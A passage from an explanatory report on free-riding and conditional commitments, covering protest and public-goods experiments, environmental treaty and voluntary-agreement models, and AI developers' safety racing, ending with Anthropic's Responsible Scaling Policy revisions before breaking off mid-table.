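But expecting many others to take part can also make people more willing to join. Hager, Hensel and colleagues, in *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, recruited 1,464 supporters of right-wing rallies and left-wing counter-protests in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout. A high forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters 0.15 standard deviations less willing to protest and left-wing supporters 0.17 more willing. The researchers suggest that the left-wing supporters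 had closer ties to their movement, enjoyed its protests more and could expect more public approval. If they're right, social rewards can outweigh the temptation to free-ride.

Evidence for complements also comes from outside Germany. According to Jarke-Neuert and colleagues, González (2020) found that Chilean pupils were more likely to skip school on national protest days if others in their network did. Cantoni and colleagues object that such studies can't separate the effect of expected turnout from the effect of other things friends pass on, such as when and where to meet. A model by Shadmehr (2021), which Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite, may reconcile some of these results. In the model, free-riding dominates when a movement has a modest goal, but when it aims to overthrow the whole system, people mainly worry about whether enough others will come.

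### Whether early success attracts more support

Signing a petition takes almost no effort, so people gain little by free-riding on other signers, and early support ought to attract more. In *Field experiments of success-breeds-success dynamics*, van de Rijt, Kang and colleagues (2014) gave a first donation to randomly chosen projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. These projects were about twice as likely as others to receive further donations. The researchers also added 12 signatures to 100 of 200 petitions on Change.org. Those petitions gained another 2.32 signatures on average, compared with 1.74 for the rest, a difference small enough to be chance.

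van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues (2016), in *Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, tried again with 400 petitions of their own, all about economic inequality. They started each one with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures from real supporters. Many later signers signed petition after petition, presumably without paying much attention to the numbers. Among people who signed only one, the average rose steadily from 0.47 signatures per petition in the lowest group to 0.81 in the highest.

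Early signatures on Change.org petitions attracted more signatures, but the effect was tiny. It took about 150 early signatures to attract one more, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when van de Rijt and colleagues included repeat signers. However, the early signatures came from strangers, and the researchers expect friends' names to have more influence. A firm would presumably take more notice of its main competitors' names than a visitor to Change.org takes of strangers' names.

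### Conditional cooperation in the laboratory

*Social Mobilization* (Rogers, Goldstein and Fox, 2018) describes the public goods game, which economists often use to study contributions. Each player receives some money and decides, usually in private, how much to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all the players, including any who gave nothing.

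Suppose four players can put money into a pool, and every dollar in it becomes $1.60, which is split equally among them. A player who puts in a dollar gets 40 cents back from it, and so loses 60 cents whatever the others do. In money terms, the players' decisions are neither complements nor substitutes, and a player who cares only about money gives nothing. Yet people often give a lot, especially when they expect others to.

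Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked players to state in advance how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. About half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, and about a third were free riders. Later experiments with the same method have also generally found more conditional cooperators than free riders. Since other people's gifts don't change what a player earns by giving, conditional cooperators must care about something besides money, probably fairness, and this makes their gifts complements to other people's.

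When a group has a fixed target, people can give less if they expect others to give more, even if they might have matched each other's contributions in an ordinary public goods game. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes an experiment in which some players reliably paid their fair share while others paid very little and relied on the rest to make up the difference. This often worked, because the cooperative players did better by filling the gap than by missing the target. It failed only when too many players held back, and then everyone lost.

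### Rivals, visibility and cost

None of these experiments involved firms, so applying their results to firms takes some guesswork. A firm is most like the Hong Kong students when it has many rivals and any of them could do the job. If 30 firms might pay for shared safety research and ten would be enough, each has good reason to hope the others will pay. With three or four rivals, a firm is more likely to be needed, and the others are more likely to notice and resent its absence. Having few rivals doesn't guarantee that decisions to join are complements, though, as the fifth column of the five-firm table shows.

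Because signatures are visible, expecting others to join can either encourage or discourage a firm from joining. When few firms have signed, signing sets a firm apart, but that advantage fades as rivals follow. When nearly all have signed, customers and regulators start asking why the rest haven't, so each new signature puts more pressure on the firms still outside. In an early draft of the canvassing study, Hensel, Hermle and colleagues found that the tendency to do less when others did more was stronger among people who cared less about their social image. Outsiders can read a list of signatories but usually can't see how well each one complies. Expecting rivals to join may therefore encourage a firm to sign but discourage it from complying.

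Expectations also matter when the cost of joining depends on what rivals do. Publishing safety tests costs a firm roughly the same whoever else has signed, but a firm that delays a product may lose customers to every rival that hasn't. Take the five-firm pledge in which each signature adds the same amount and is worth $10 million to the firm that signs. At a flat cost of $4 million, every firm joins whatever the others do. But if a member also loses $5 million of business to each rival outside the pledge, joining alone costs $24 million, while joining with three rivals costs $9 million. The firm now joins only if it expects at least three of its four rivals to join.

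## Why some firms join under a threat of regulation while others free-ride

When each signature adds less than the one before, as in the last column of the five-firm table, three firms join, two free-ride, and no firm wants to switch. Economists call such a group of members a stable coalition. A government can produce the same split by threatening a whole industry with a tax or a law, because every firm escapes the threat if enough of them act.

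### Groups that no firm wants to join or leave

Suppose k firms have signed a pledge. Write M(k) for the payoff to each member and F(k) for the payoff to each firm outside. The coalition is stable if both of these hold:

M(k) ≥ F(k − 1)

F(k) ≥ M(k + 1)

The first inequality means that no member gains by leaving, since a firm that leaves becomes an outsider to a group of k − 1. The second means that no outsider gains by joining. Economists call these conditions internal and external stability. They usually also require members to do at least as well as they would with no agreement.

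The idea comes from the study of cartels. Firms outside a cartel can sell as much as they like at the higher price that its members secure by selling less. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) showed that all firms gain from such a cartel, but outsiders gain more than members. It also proved that a stable cartel always exists if the market has a finite number of firms with the same costs. With infinitely many tiny firms, no single exit would lower the price, so every member would want to leave.

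Economists later applied the same test to environmental treaties. Countries are in much the same position as firms considering a pledge, because no court can make them join or stay. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, found that stable treaties exist but tend to include only a fraction of the countries that negotiate them. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that treaties could do little in either of his two models, one in which countries choose once and one in which they choose repeatedly.

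### Why large treaties tend to achieve little

Barrett's *The economics of international agreements* (1995), a report for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, gives an example with ten identical countries. Each country's payoff is 10Q − q²/8, where q is the amount of pollution it removes and Q is the total for all ten. A country acting alone removes 40 units, because removing more would cost it more than it gains. Treaty members also count the gains to each other, so if k countries join, each removes 40k units.

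| Countries in the treaty | Units removed by each member | Payoff to each member | Payoff to each outsider | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 3,800 | 38,000 |
| 2 | 80 | 4,000 | 4,600 | 44,800 |
| 3 | 120 | 4,600 | 6,200 | 57,200 |
| 4 | 160 | 5,600 | 8,600 | 74,000 |
| 10 | 400 | 20,000 | – | 200,000 |

A country that leaves a treaty of k members raises its own payoff by 200(k − 1)(k − 3). It gains nothing by leaving a treaty of three, 600 by leaving a treaty of four, and 12,600 by leaving a treaty of all ten countries. If countries join when they would do equally well outside, the stable treaty has three members and achieves about 12 per cent of the possible gains from full cooperation among the ten. The stable treaty would still have three members if there were 100 countries.

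When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by removing less themselves. If one of four members leaves, the other three each go from removing 160 units to 120. But they reduce their effort only as far as suits them, which isn't enough to keep the fourth country in.

Under other assumptions about costs and benefits, a stable treaty can include anywhere from no countries to all of them. Even then, Barrett found that many countries sign only when full cooperation would be only slightly better for them than acting separately. When one country leaves a large treaty, the others are barely hurt and have little reason to respond, and a country thinking of leaving knows this. In a 1991 version of their paper, Carraro and Siniscalco had similarly found that large coalitions could be stable if countries were little affected by each other's pollution. Finus (2004) writes in *Modesty pays*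 that stable coalitions are small under a wide range of assumptions about costs and benefits.

The hardest case for this result is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which most of the world agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In the report's last chapter, *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, Barrett argues that it fits after all. In 1988 the EPA estimated that carrying out the protocol would cost the United States $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $1.4 trillion even if no other country did the same. A country that gains so much by acting alone hardly needs a treaty, and Barrett suggests that the protocol may have achieved little more than countries would have done separately. His suggestion seems too strong, because the EPA put the American benefit at about $3.6 trillion if the other countries took part too. The protocol also banned trade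 in the chemicals with outsiders, which gave countries another reason to sign.

Barrett's small coalitions depend on the assumptions that countries are identical, that members choose what is best for them as a group, that nobody pays anybody else to join, and that a country thinking of leaving expects the others to stay. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, attribute the small numbers entirely to the stability test. Economists who instead assume that one exit would destroy the whole treaty conclude that every country will stay in. Grabisch and colleagues also find that larger coalitions can be stable if leaving is costly, as it may be for a firm that has publicly praised a pledge.

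Stable coalitions may be larger and more useful when member countries have different costs and benefits, according to work that *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) draws on. But Grabisch and colleagues describe a study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which the large coalitions depended on countries that contributed little, so membership grew much more than the benefit did.

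### Two firms and a threatened tax

When a country leaves an agreement in Barrett's model, the remaining members cut back their efforts slightly. A firm that leaves a voluntary commitment under threat of regulation may face much worse, because the government punishes the whole industry if too few firms act.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, start with an industry of two identical firms. A firm that emits e units of pollution earns a profit of 100 − (10 − e)². Without regulation, each firm emits 10 units and earns 100, so total emissions are 20. The government wants to reduce the total to 16. It lets the firms try to meet this target voluntarily, but if they miss it, it will tax both firms on every unit they emit.

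The government would set the tax just high enough to reach the target. Under a tax of t per unit, a firm does best by emitting 10 − t/2 units, so a tax of 4 brings each firm down to 8. Each then earns 96 before tax, pays 32 and keeps 64.

If both firms join the pledge, each cuts its emissions to 8 units and keeps its full profit of 96. If only one joins, the other keeps emitting 10 units and earns 100, so the member has to cut to 6 and earns 84. The table shows one firm's profit for this target and for two stricter ones.

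| | Rival joins | Rival stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Target of 16: join | 96 | 84 |
| Target of 16: stay out | 100 | 64 |
| Target of 12: join | 84 | 36 |
| Target of 12: stay out | 100 | 36 |
| Target of 10: join | 75 | 0 |
| Target of 10: stay out | 100 | 25 |

With a target of 16, a firm whose rival joins earns 100 by staying out and 96 by joining, so it stays out. If its rival stays out, it earns 84 by joining and only 64 by staying out, so it joins. Exactly one firm therefore joins. It meets the whole target alone and earns less than the free-rider, but it doesn't leave because both firms would then be taxed.

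Dawson and Segerson can't always predict which of the two firms joins, even when the firms differ. In another of their examples, one firm would emit 10 units and the other 12 if left alone, and the target is 18. Either firm would meet the target on its own to avoid the tax, so either could be the one that joins.

A target of 12 requires a tax of 8, which would leave each firm with 36. A lone member would have to cut to 2 units and would also earn 36. One firm joining is still an equilibrium, since the member gains nothing by leaving. But nobody joining is now an equilibrium too, because a firm that joined alone would gain nothing, even though the free-rider would gain a lot.

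Dawson and Segerson also consider a stricter target of 10, at which the free-rider joins too. A lone member would have to stop emitting to meet this target and would earn nothing, which is worse than the 25 it would keep under the tax. If one firm left, the other would therefore leave too, and both would face the tax. A firm that leaves can expect to earn 25 rather than 100, so both stay in and earn 75 each.

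Whether one firm joins while the other free-rides depends on whether the firm left in the pledge can abandon it. If both firms had to decide once and for all, each would do better by staying out whatever the other did, so neither would join. Dawson and Segerson think members of a voluntary pledge are free to abandon it, because nothing binds them.

### Any number of firms

Dawson and Segerson prove that the same logic holds for any number of identical firms. A coalition will meet the target rather than pay the tax only if it has at least a minimum number of members, k*. If it has more than k*, any one member can earn more by leaving, because the others will still meet the target. A coalition that meets the target is therefore stable only if it has exactly k* members. Such a coalition always exists, and one can find it by starting with every firm and removing one at a time until one more exit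 would make the rest prefer to pay the tax.

Their profit function gives k* directly. If the target requires an average cut of a units from each of N firms, then k members must each cut Na/k units and will earn 100 − (Na/k)². Under the tax every firm would keep 100 − 20a + a². Members prefer the pledge if

k ≥ N × √(a / (20 − a))

and k* is the smallest whole number that satisfies this. The table applies the formula to ten firms that would emit 100 units between them if left alone.

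| Target | Members (k*) | Profit of each member | Profit of each free-rider | Profit of each firm under the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | 75 | 100 | 64 |
| 50 | 6 | 31 | 100 | 25 |
| 20 | 9 | 21 | 100 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 19 | – | 1 |

The industry meets the target in all four rows, but every firm joins only in the last. Partial membership is the normal result. Full membership is more likely in a small industry, where losing one firm adds a lot to the burden on each of the others. To halve its emissions, an industry of two firms needs both to join, an industry of ten needs six, and an industry of 100 needs 58.

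With a target of 80, each of the four members is pivotal, because the other three would give up if it left. The members correctly believe that the pledge needs every one of them, as do the other six firms in believing that it doesn't need them. A fifth member would make the pledge look stronger, but any one of the five could then leave without the others giving up. Spare members therefore make this kind of pledge unstable, although they make a movement more secure in Goodin's account.

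The threat also explains why the coalitions can be much larger than Barrett's. His treaty members could respond to an exit only by cutting back a little. Here a single exit costs the leaver the whole difference between membership and the tax, and the government imposes that punishment instead of the members.

Nobody joining is also an equilibrium in all four rows, since no firm could meet the target alone. Dawson and Segerson expect firms to avoid this outcome, because every firm does at least as well if the pledge succeeds and some do better. This may be optimistic, because each firm wants others to join while it free-rides, and they could easily wait for each other until the deadline.

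A trade association might solve this by assigning the work. Dawson and Segerson attribute this argument to Nyborg, who studied Norwegian agreements on packaging waste that firms made under threat of a tax. The European Environment Agency was less confident. It found a good deal of free-riding by small and medium-sized firms in agreements that trade associations had made for their industries, and worried that this could endanger whole agreements even when the free-riders' own pollution hardly mattered.

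Olson expected small firms to leave the work to large ones, and the threat of a tax may encourage this. Suppose one firm produces half of an industry's pollution and the target is a 60 per cent cut. The other firms couldn't meet the target even by closing down, so the large firm knows that the target can't be met without it, while a small firm can rarely be sure that its own participation is necessary.

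Even a successful pledge of this kind cuts emissions at a higher cost than the tax would. With two firms and a target of 16, the lone member spends 16 to cut its emissions by four units. If each firm had cut two units, as under the tax, they would have spent 8 in total. The industry still prefers the pledge because the two firms together keep 184, compared with 128 after tax.

### Cleaning up before anyone demands a law

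In Dawson and Segerson's model, the government announces a target and waits. Often, though, firms act before anyone has announced anything, because they fear that someone will soon ask for a law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000), the threat comes from the public. Firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers see what the firms have done and decide whether to organise and lobby for stricter rules, which takes time and money. If consumers lobby, firms lobby back.

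Suppose a law would be worth $30 million to consumers, and lobbying successfully for it would cost them $20 million. If firms voluntarily do a third of what the law would require, and this is worth $10 million to consumers, the law would add only $20 million. Consumers would then gain nothing by lobbying for it, and the firms would avoid the other two-thirds of its requirements.

How much firms clean up voluntarily depends on how hard it is for the public to organise. If a law is worth $30 million to consumers and winning it would cost them $25 million, firms can prevent it by offering only $5 million worth of clean-up. If winning it would cost more than $30 million, firms needn't do anything. If it would cost only $2 million, firms would have to do nearly everything the law requires, and they may prefer to fight it. Maxwell and colleagues therefore warn that subsidising consumer groups could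 backfire by making firms give up on voluntary clean-up.

Maxwell and colleagues concentrate on a different form of free-riding, in which all firms do the same amount but may all do too little. If the amount needed from each firm to prevent lobbying is small enough, every firm does it because each is pivotal, meaning that consumers would start to lobby if it did less. If the amount is larger, each firm would rather do nothing and face a fight over regulation. Firms that can agree on a joint clean-up can prevent a law in more cases than firms that act separately. Maxwell and colleagues conclude that competition law should allow such agreements.

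Maxwell and colleagues tested whether firms clean up more when a law seems more likely. They looked at each American state's releases of 17 toxic chemicals that the 33/50 programme later targeted. National releases fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992, although no regulation required it. They measured the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council, two large conservation groups. States where this share was higher had lower releases for every dollar of goods that the main polluting industries shipped.

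Local pollution might lead people to join environmental groups or to move away, so Maxwell and colleagues predicted each state's membership from factors such as education and voting, and used the prediction in place of actual membership. This helps only if education and voting affect pollution mainly through the threat of regulation. That seems doubtful, because managers in a well-educated, environmentally minded state may also worry about their reputations or care about pollution themselves. From 1989 the public could look up what individual factories released, which gave firms another reason to clean up. The study is reasonable evidence that public pressure reduces pollution, but weaker evidence that firms respond because they fear regulation.

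### Whether firms believe the threat

In all these models the threat is real and firms know it. Lyon and Maxwell (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argue that governments often turn to voluntary programmes because they have no threat to make. In early 1993 the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax. The National Association of Manufacturers helped organise an alliance of 1,400 lobbies against it, and by June the White House had withdrawn the plan. The administration's climate plan, published in October, relied instead on subsidies and voluntary programmes. Lyon and Maxwell interviewed several current and former EPA officials, none of whom described threats as important to the creation of such programmes. Firms seem to have joined for the help that the programmes offered only to members.

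Full membership doesn't show that a threat was strong, because firms may all join even when they only partly believe it. Suppose the two firms in the earlier example, with a target of 16, think the government has only a 30 per cent chance of passing the tax if they miss the target. Without a pledge, each expects to earn about 89. Neither would meet the target alone, since that would earn it only 84. If they meet it together, each earns 96, and each knows that the other would give up if left alone, so the coalition of two is stable. If they thought the tax less likely, both would still join until they put the chance below about 11 per cent, and then neither would.

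### Whether anyone can measure the target

If a government sets a target for total pollution, its threat of regulation can work without anyone checking individual polluters. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, consider farms that drain into the same lake or river. An inspector can't easily tell which farm a pollutant came from, but can test the water, and the government can threaten to tax all the farmers if the water is too dirty.

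Many pledges have no such total. If firms promise to test their products carefully, nobody can measure how careful the industry is overall, and years may pass before an accident shows that it wasn't careful enough. A member then can't tell whether one more exit would lead the government to regulate, and the government can't tell whether it should.

Even where someone can measure the total, doing so takes time. Dawson and Segerson assume that the government notices a failure and imposes the tax at once. If this instead took a year, one of the two firms with a target of 10 would earn 100 instead of 75 for that year by leaving, and then 25 instead of 75 in every later year. Only a very short-sighted firm would leave for that, but a delay of five years would tempt many more.

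### Firms that differ

Firms differ in size, costs and how much a law would hurt them. In Segerson and Wu's model, the farmers also differ, and the government can't design an ordinary tax that both makes the cheapest clean-up an equilibrium and rules out free-riding. Some farmers may still leave the work to their neighbours, or all of them may fail to act. The government can solve both problems if it can also charge the tax for the period in which the farmers missed the target, though governments can rarely backdate a tax. The backdated charge works because nobody gains by waiting.

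Some firms may even want the law. A firm that already meets the proposed standard would lose little and might welcome the costs to its rivals. Neither Dawson and Segerson nor Maxwell and colleagues include such a firm. Its presence would weaken the threat, which only motivates firms that want to avoid the law. A government could instead exempt only the firms that join. Firms that stayed out would then still face the law, so they would have little reason to free-ride.

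### When the threat fades

Segerson and Wu assume that the government keeps the threat in place indefinitely and imposes a permanent tax the first time the farmers miss the target. If the government dropped the threat after the farmers met the target one year, they would have no reason to do anything the next year. The government can foresee this, so its promise to leave them alone may not be believable.

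How much a fading threat matters depends on whether firms can easily undo what they have done. Maxwell and colleagues assume that they can't, for instance because they have built the cleaner process into their factories. A chemical maker that has replaced a toxic solvent may have no reason to switch back when a new government loses interest. But a firm that has promised to fund testing every year can stop in the next budget. If the members all signed for fear of the same law, they will have the same reason to stop at about the same time.

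Cleaning up early also carries a risk. In *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2016), a firm that does a lot voluntarily may help prevent a law, but it also shows regulators how much it can do. If the law passes anyway, they may demand more from that firm than from rivals that did nothing. A firm that expects the law to pass whatever it does may therefore stay out of a pledge it could easily afford to keep.

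## Promises that hold only if others make them too

A firm that would act if its rivals did can make a conditional commitment, which binds it only if named others make, or keep, the same promise. In Dawson and Segerson's model, members stayed because one more exit would have led the government to tax them all. Firms can sometimes get a similar effect without a government by attaching the right condition to a pledge.

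### How a condition changes the choice

In the earlier industry of five firms, nobody signs because joining costs a firm $10 million and its own signature is worth only $9 million to it. Suppose the firms rewrite the pledge so that it binds nobody until all five have signed. The table gives one firm's payoff in millions of dollars.

| Rivals that sign | Ordinary pledge: sign | Ordinary pledge: stay out | Conditional pledge: sign | Conditional pledge: stay out |
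|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 26 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 0 |

The firm always does $1 million better by staying out of the ordinary pledge. Under the conditional pledge, it pays only if the others do and benefits only if it pays, so signing never hurts it and may earn it $35 million.

Making each promise conditional on the others turns a free-rider problem into a coordination problem, in which the firms all want the same outcome but each will act only if it expects the others to. Nobody signing is still an equilibrium, since a single signature achieves nothing, but it is much easier to escape. If signing costs $50,000 in staff time, a firm should sign as long as it thinks there is at least a 1 in 700 chance that all four rivals will.

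This assumes that firms do what they signed up to do. Signatures are public, but it is usually hard to see whether a firm has complied, and each of the five firms would earn $36 million instead of $35 million by signing, doing nothing and letting the other four do the work. Suppose that if the others find out, they abandon the pledge at once and everyone gets nothing. A firm then gains by shirking only if the chance of being found out is below about 3 per cent, so even poor monitoring would deter it.

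A pledge to hold back a product needs much better monitoring, because a firm that shirks also takes customers from firms that comply. If secret shirking brought in another $30 million, the other firms would need about a 47 per cent chance of catching it.

### Minimum-participation rules

A sponsor can set a minimum number of members for the pledge to take effect, rather than requiring every firm to sign. Economists call this a minimum-participation rule. When membership is exactly at the minimum, each member is pivotal, because the pledge lapses if one leaves. A firm deciding whether to provide the last missing signature is also pivotal.

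In the five-firm example, if the quorum is three and exactly three firms sign, each member gets $17 million and each of the two outsiders gets $27 million. If the quorum is four and exactly four sign, each member gets $26 million and the outsider gets $36 million. Only a quorum of five prevents free-riding, because the commitment then takes effect only if every firm signs.

A sponsor may still not want to require unanimity, because one stubborn or distracted firm could then block the pledge. Suppose each of the five firms is 90 per cent likely to sign. The chance that all five sign is only 59 per cent, but the chance that at least four do is 92 per cent. This slight unreliability also makes free-riding risky under a quorum of four. A firm that stays out gains $1 million if all its rivals sign, but there is a 29 per cent chance that exactly three do, in which case it forgoes $26 million. So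 each firm signs, even though the pledge needs only four of them.

A quorum can give a country bargaining power if the treaty can't take effect without it. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrial countries responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When the United States, with 36 per cent, pulled out in 2001, Russia's 17 per cent became indispensable. Russia ratified in 2004, a few months after the European Union had agreed to back its entry into the World Trade Organization. Olson had roughly this kind of hold-out in mind when he rejected unanimity rules, but because the quorum was below 100 per cent, the protocol could survive the American exit.

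Under a quorum, a pledge takes effect once enough firms sign it, and they all start together. A promise to match rivals may never lead to action, because two firms that each promise to follow the other both keep their word if neither acts.

### Laboratory tests

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) separated the fear of contributing in vain from the temptation to free-ride. They gave each member of a group of seven $5 to keep or contribute. If enough people contributed, everyone received a $10 bonus, including those who had kept their money. About half contributed. When the researchers promised to return contributions if too few people gave, as a quorum does, the share rose only to a little under 60 per cent. When they instead made non-contributors give up their $5 if the group succeeded, so that free-riding earned no more than contributing, nearly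 90 per cent contributed.

Each group needed only three or five of its seven members to contribute, so even with the money-back guarantee, people could still hope that others would pay. This suggests that setting a pledge's quorum well below the whole industry reassures firms but doesn't lead many more of them to join.

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) let players in groups of four set up an institution that would make its members contribute everything to a common pool. Players first chose whether to join. Those who volunteered then voted, and the institution came into force only if they all agreed. Outsiders could give nothing and still share the pool. In one version, each token in the pool paid every player 0.4 tokens, so if three members each gave a token, they each got 1.2 back, while the outsider got 1.2 and kept their own token. Self-interested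 players could therefore have settled for an institution of three.

The players often set up institutions, and both contributions and earnings rose. But they were unwilling to accept an institution that left someone outside to free-ride, even when they would have gained from it, and most of those they set up covered the whole group. In effect, they required all four players to join when three would have been enough. Their refusal looks spiteful, but it also gives the fourth player a reason to join, because the others won't go ahead alone. Managers may resent free-riders less than students do, but a firm has more reason to insist that everyone joins, because the free-riders are also its competitors.

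In *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism*, Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) let each player offer to contribute if the total number of contributors reached a minimum that the player chose. Groups did better with these offers than when players simply decided whether to contribute. Something similar could suit an industry whose firms disagree about how many rivals they need to join them.

What firms commit to also matters. In *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021) had people with different costs and benefits negotiate contributions to a public good. Groups that negotiated one common commitment cooperated more than groups that tailored a commitment to each member or had each member offer their own. This held whether or not the agreement was enforceable. A common number is easy to reciprocate, but firms that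 each write their own safety policy must first work out whether a rival's policy is as demanding as theirs.

### When AI developers compete

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked with OpenAI at the time, argued that competition could lead AI companies to spend too little on safety. They treated this as a collective action problem and listed five things that make cooperation more likely. Each of them changes one term in a simple comparison. If q is the chance that a rival will be careful, a firm does better by being careful when

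q × (both careful) + (1 − q) × (only I am careful) > q × (only my rival is careful) + (1 − q) × (neither is careful)

Trust between developers makes each more confident that the other will be careful. A large shared gain from cooperating makes the outcome better when both are careful, and a shared downside makes it worse for everyone when nobody is. A firm with low exposure loses little if it is the only careful one. A firm with low advantage gains little by being the only careless one.

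Suppose the payoffs are 40 if both firms are careful, −20 for being careful alone, 50 for being careless alone and 0 if neither is careful. No amount of trust will make a firm careful. If customers or regulators punish carelessness enough to cut the payoff for being careless alone from 50 to 30, a firm will be careful when it thinks its rival is at least 67 per cent likely to be. If the loss from being careful alone also falls from 20 to 10, the required likelihood drops to 50 per cent. Trust therefore helps only once something else has made carelessness less attractive. Askell and her co-authors recommended correcting false beliefs about the race, collaborating on shared research problems, opening development to oversight and rewarding high standards.

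*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) tests conditional promises in a mathematical model. Two firms race for a large prize. A careless firm moves s times as fast as a careful one, but runs a risk r of a disaster that wipes out its gains. Each firm's payoff per unit of time, as a share of the prize, is roughly as follows:

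| | Rival is careful | Rival is careless |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1/2 | 0 |
| Careless | s(1 − r) | s(1 − r)/2 |

If carelessness makes a firm s times as fast, the two firms do better when both are careful than when both are careless, provided the risk, r, is above 1 − 1/s. But a firm equally likely to meet a careful or a careless rival earns more by being careful only when r is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between them, firms that copy whatever earns most become careless, and both end up worse off than if both had been careful. When the risk is below 33 per cent, both firms do better by being fast, and a blanket penalty for carelessness would only slow them down, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation.

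In one model, firms can promise each other to work safely before a race begins. The promise stands only if both accept it, and otherwise each firm does as it likes. Some firms refuse. Of those that accept, some keep the promise, some break it, and some keep it and also punish a partner who breaks it, at a loss to themselves. Punishment slows the offender down, and either a rival or an outside institution can impose it. With such sanctions, firms became careful where carelessness hurt them both and remained free to move fast where speed was better, a combination that blanket penalties couldn't achieve.

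The good result depends on punishing firms that break the promise. Without punishment, a firm could accept the promise, break it and win the race against a partner that kept it. The model also includes only the harm that a disaster does to the careless firm. Anyone worried about disasters that hurt millions of bystanders would not accept a 30 per cent risk for the sake of speed, so the case against blanket rules is much weaker for such disasters.

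Someone also has to notice when a firm breaks its promise. In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) modelled private inspectors of AI companies and found that paying them only for the violations they catch can backfire, because companies learn to adjust their behaviour to how hard the inspectors look. They recommended paying inspectors by default and withholding the money if they miss a violation they should have found.

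Openness can also increase danger. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. In the model, the more the teams know about each other's capabilities, the greater the danger, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to skip precautions. Conditional commitments require firms to see each other's precautions, but a firm may find it hard to show its precautions without also revealing its progress.

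### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy was Anthropic's own rather than a shared pledge, but the company hoped rivals would copy it. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute.

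Under the policy, if a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards in place, which it called an AI Safety Level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fell behind.

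Anthropic's promise to pause was conditional from the start, though few people seem to have noticed. As Williams and Freund recount, Anthropic reserved the right in 2023 to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version extended this exception to ordinary careless competitors. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also press the US government to act.

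Anthropic met the one major test it faced under the old policy when it activated its third safety level, ASL-3, in May 2025. ASL-3 is mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from getting help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) described activating it as feasible for one company at reasonable cost.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0 and dropped the implied promise to pause. It gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one had not persuaded governments or rivals of anything. Politicians had lost interest in safety rules. And the safeguards planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state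 hackers, is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026) rests on a collective action argument. It warns that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company therefore separates what it will do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections, from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it won't promise to follow alone.

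Whether this argument holds depends on how rivals react. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, which gives a combined risk of about 9.6 per cent. If one pauses for safety work and cuts its own risk to 0.5 per cent while the others carry on unchanged, the combined risk falls to 8.2 per cent. But if the pause draws customers and researchers to the other four, and the extra speed raises each one's risk to 3 per cent, the combined risk rises to about 11.9 per cent. Anthropic's argument holds only in something like the second case, and the company admitted in February 2026 that this situation had not yet arisen.

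### Three scenarios for rivals

An appendix to the policy lists Anthropic's promises for three situations. Two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
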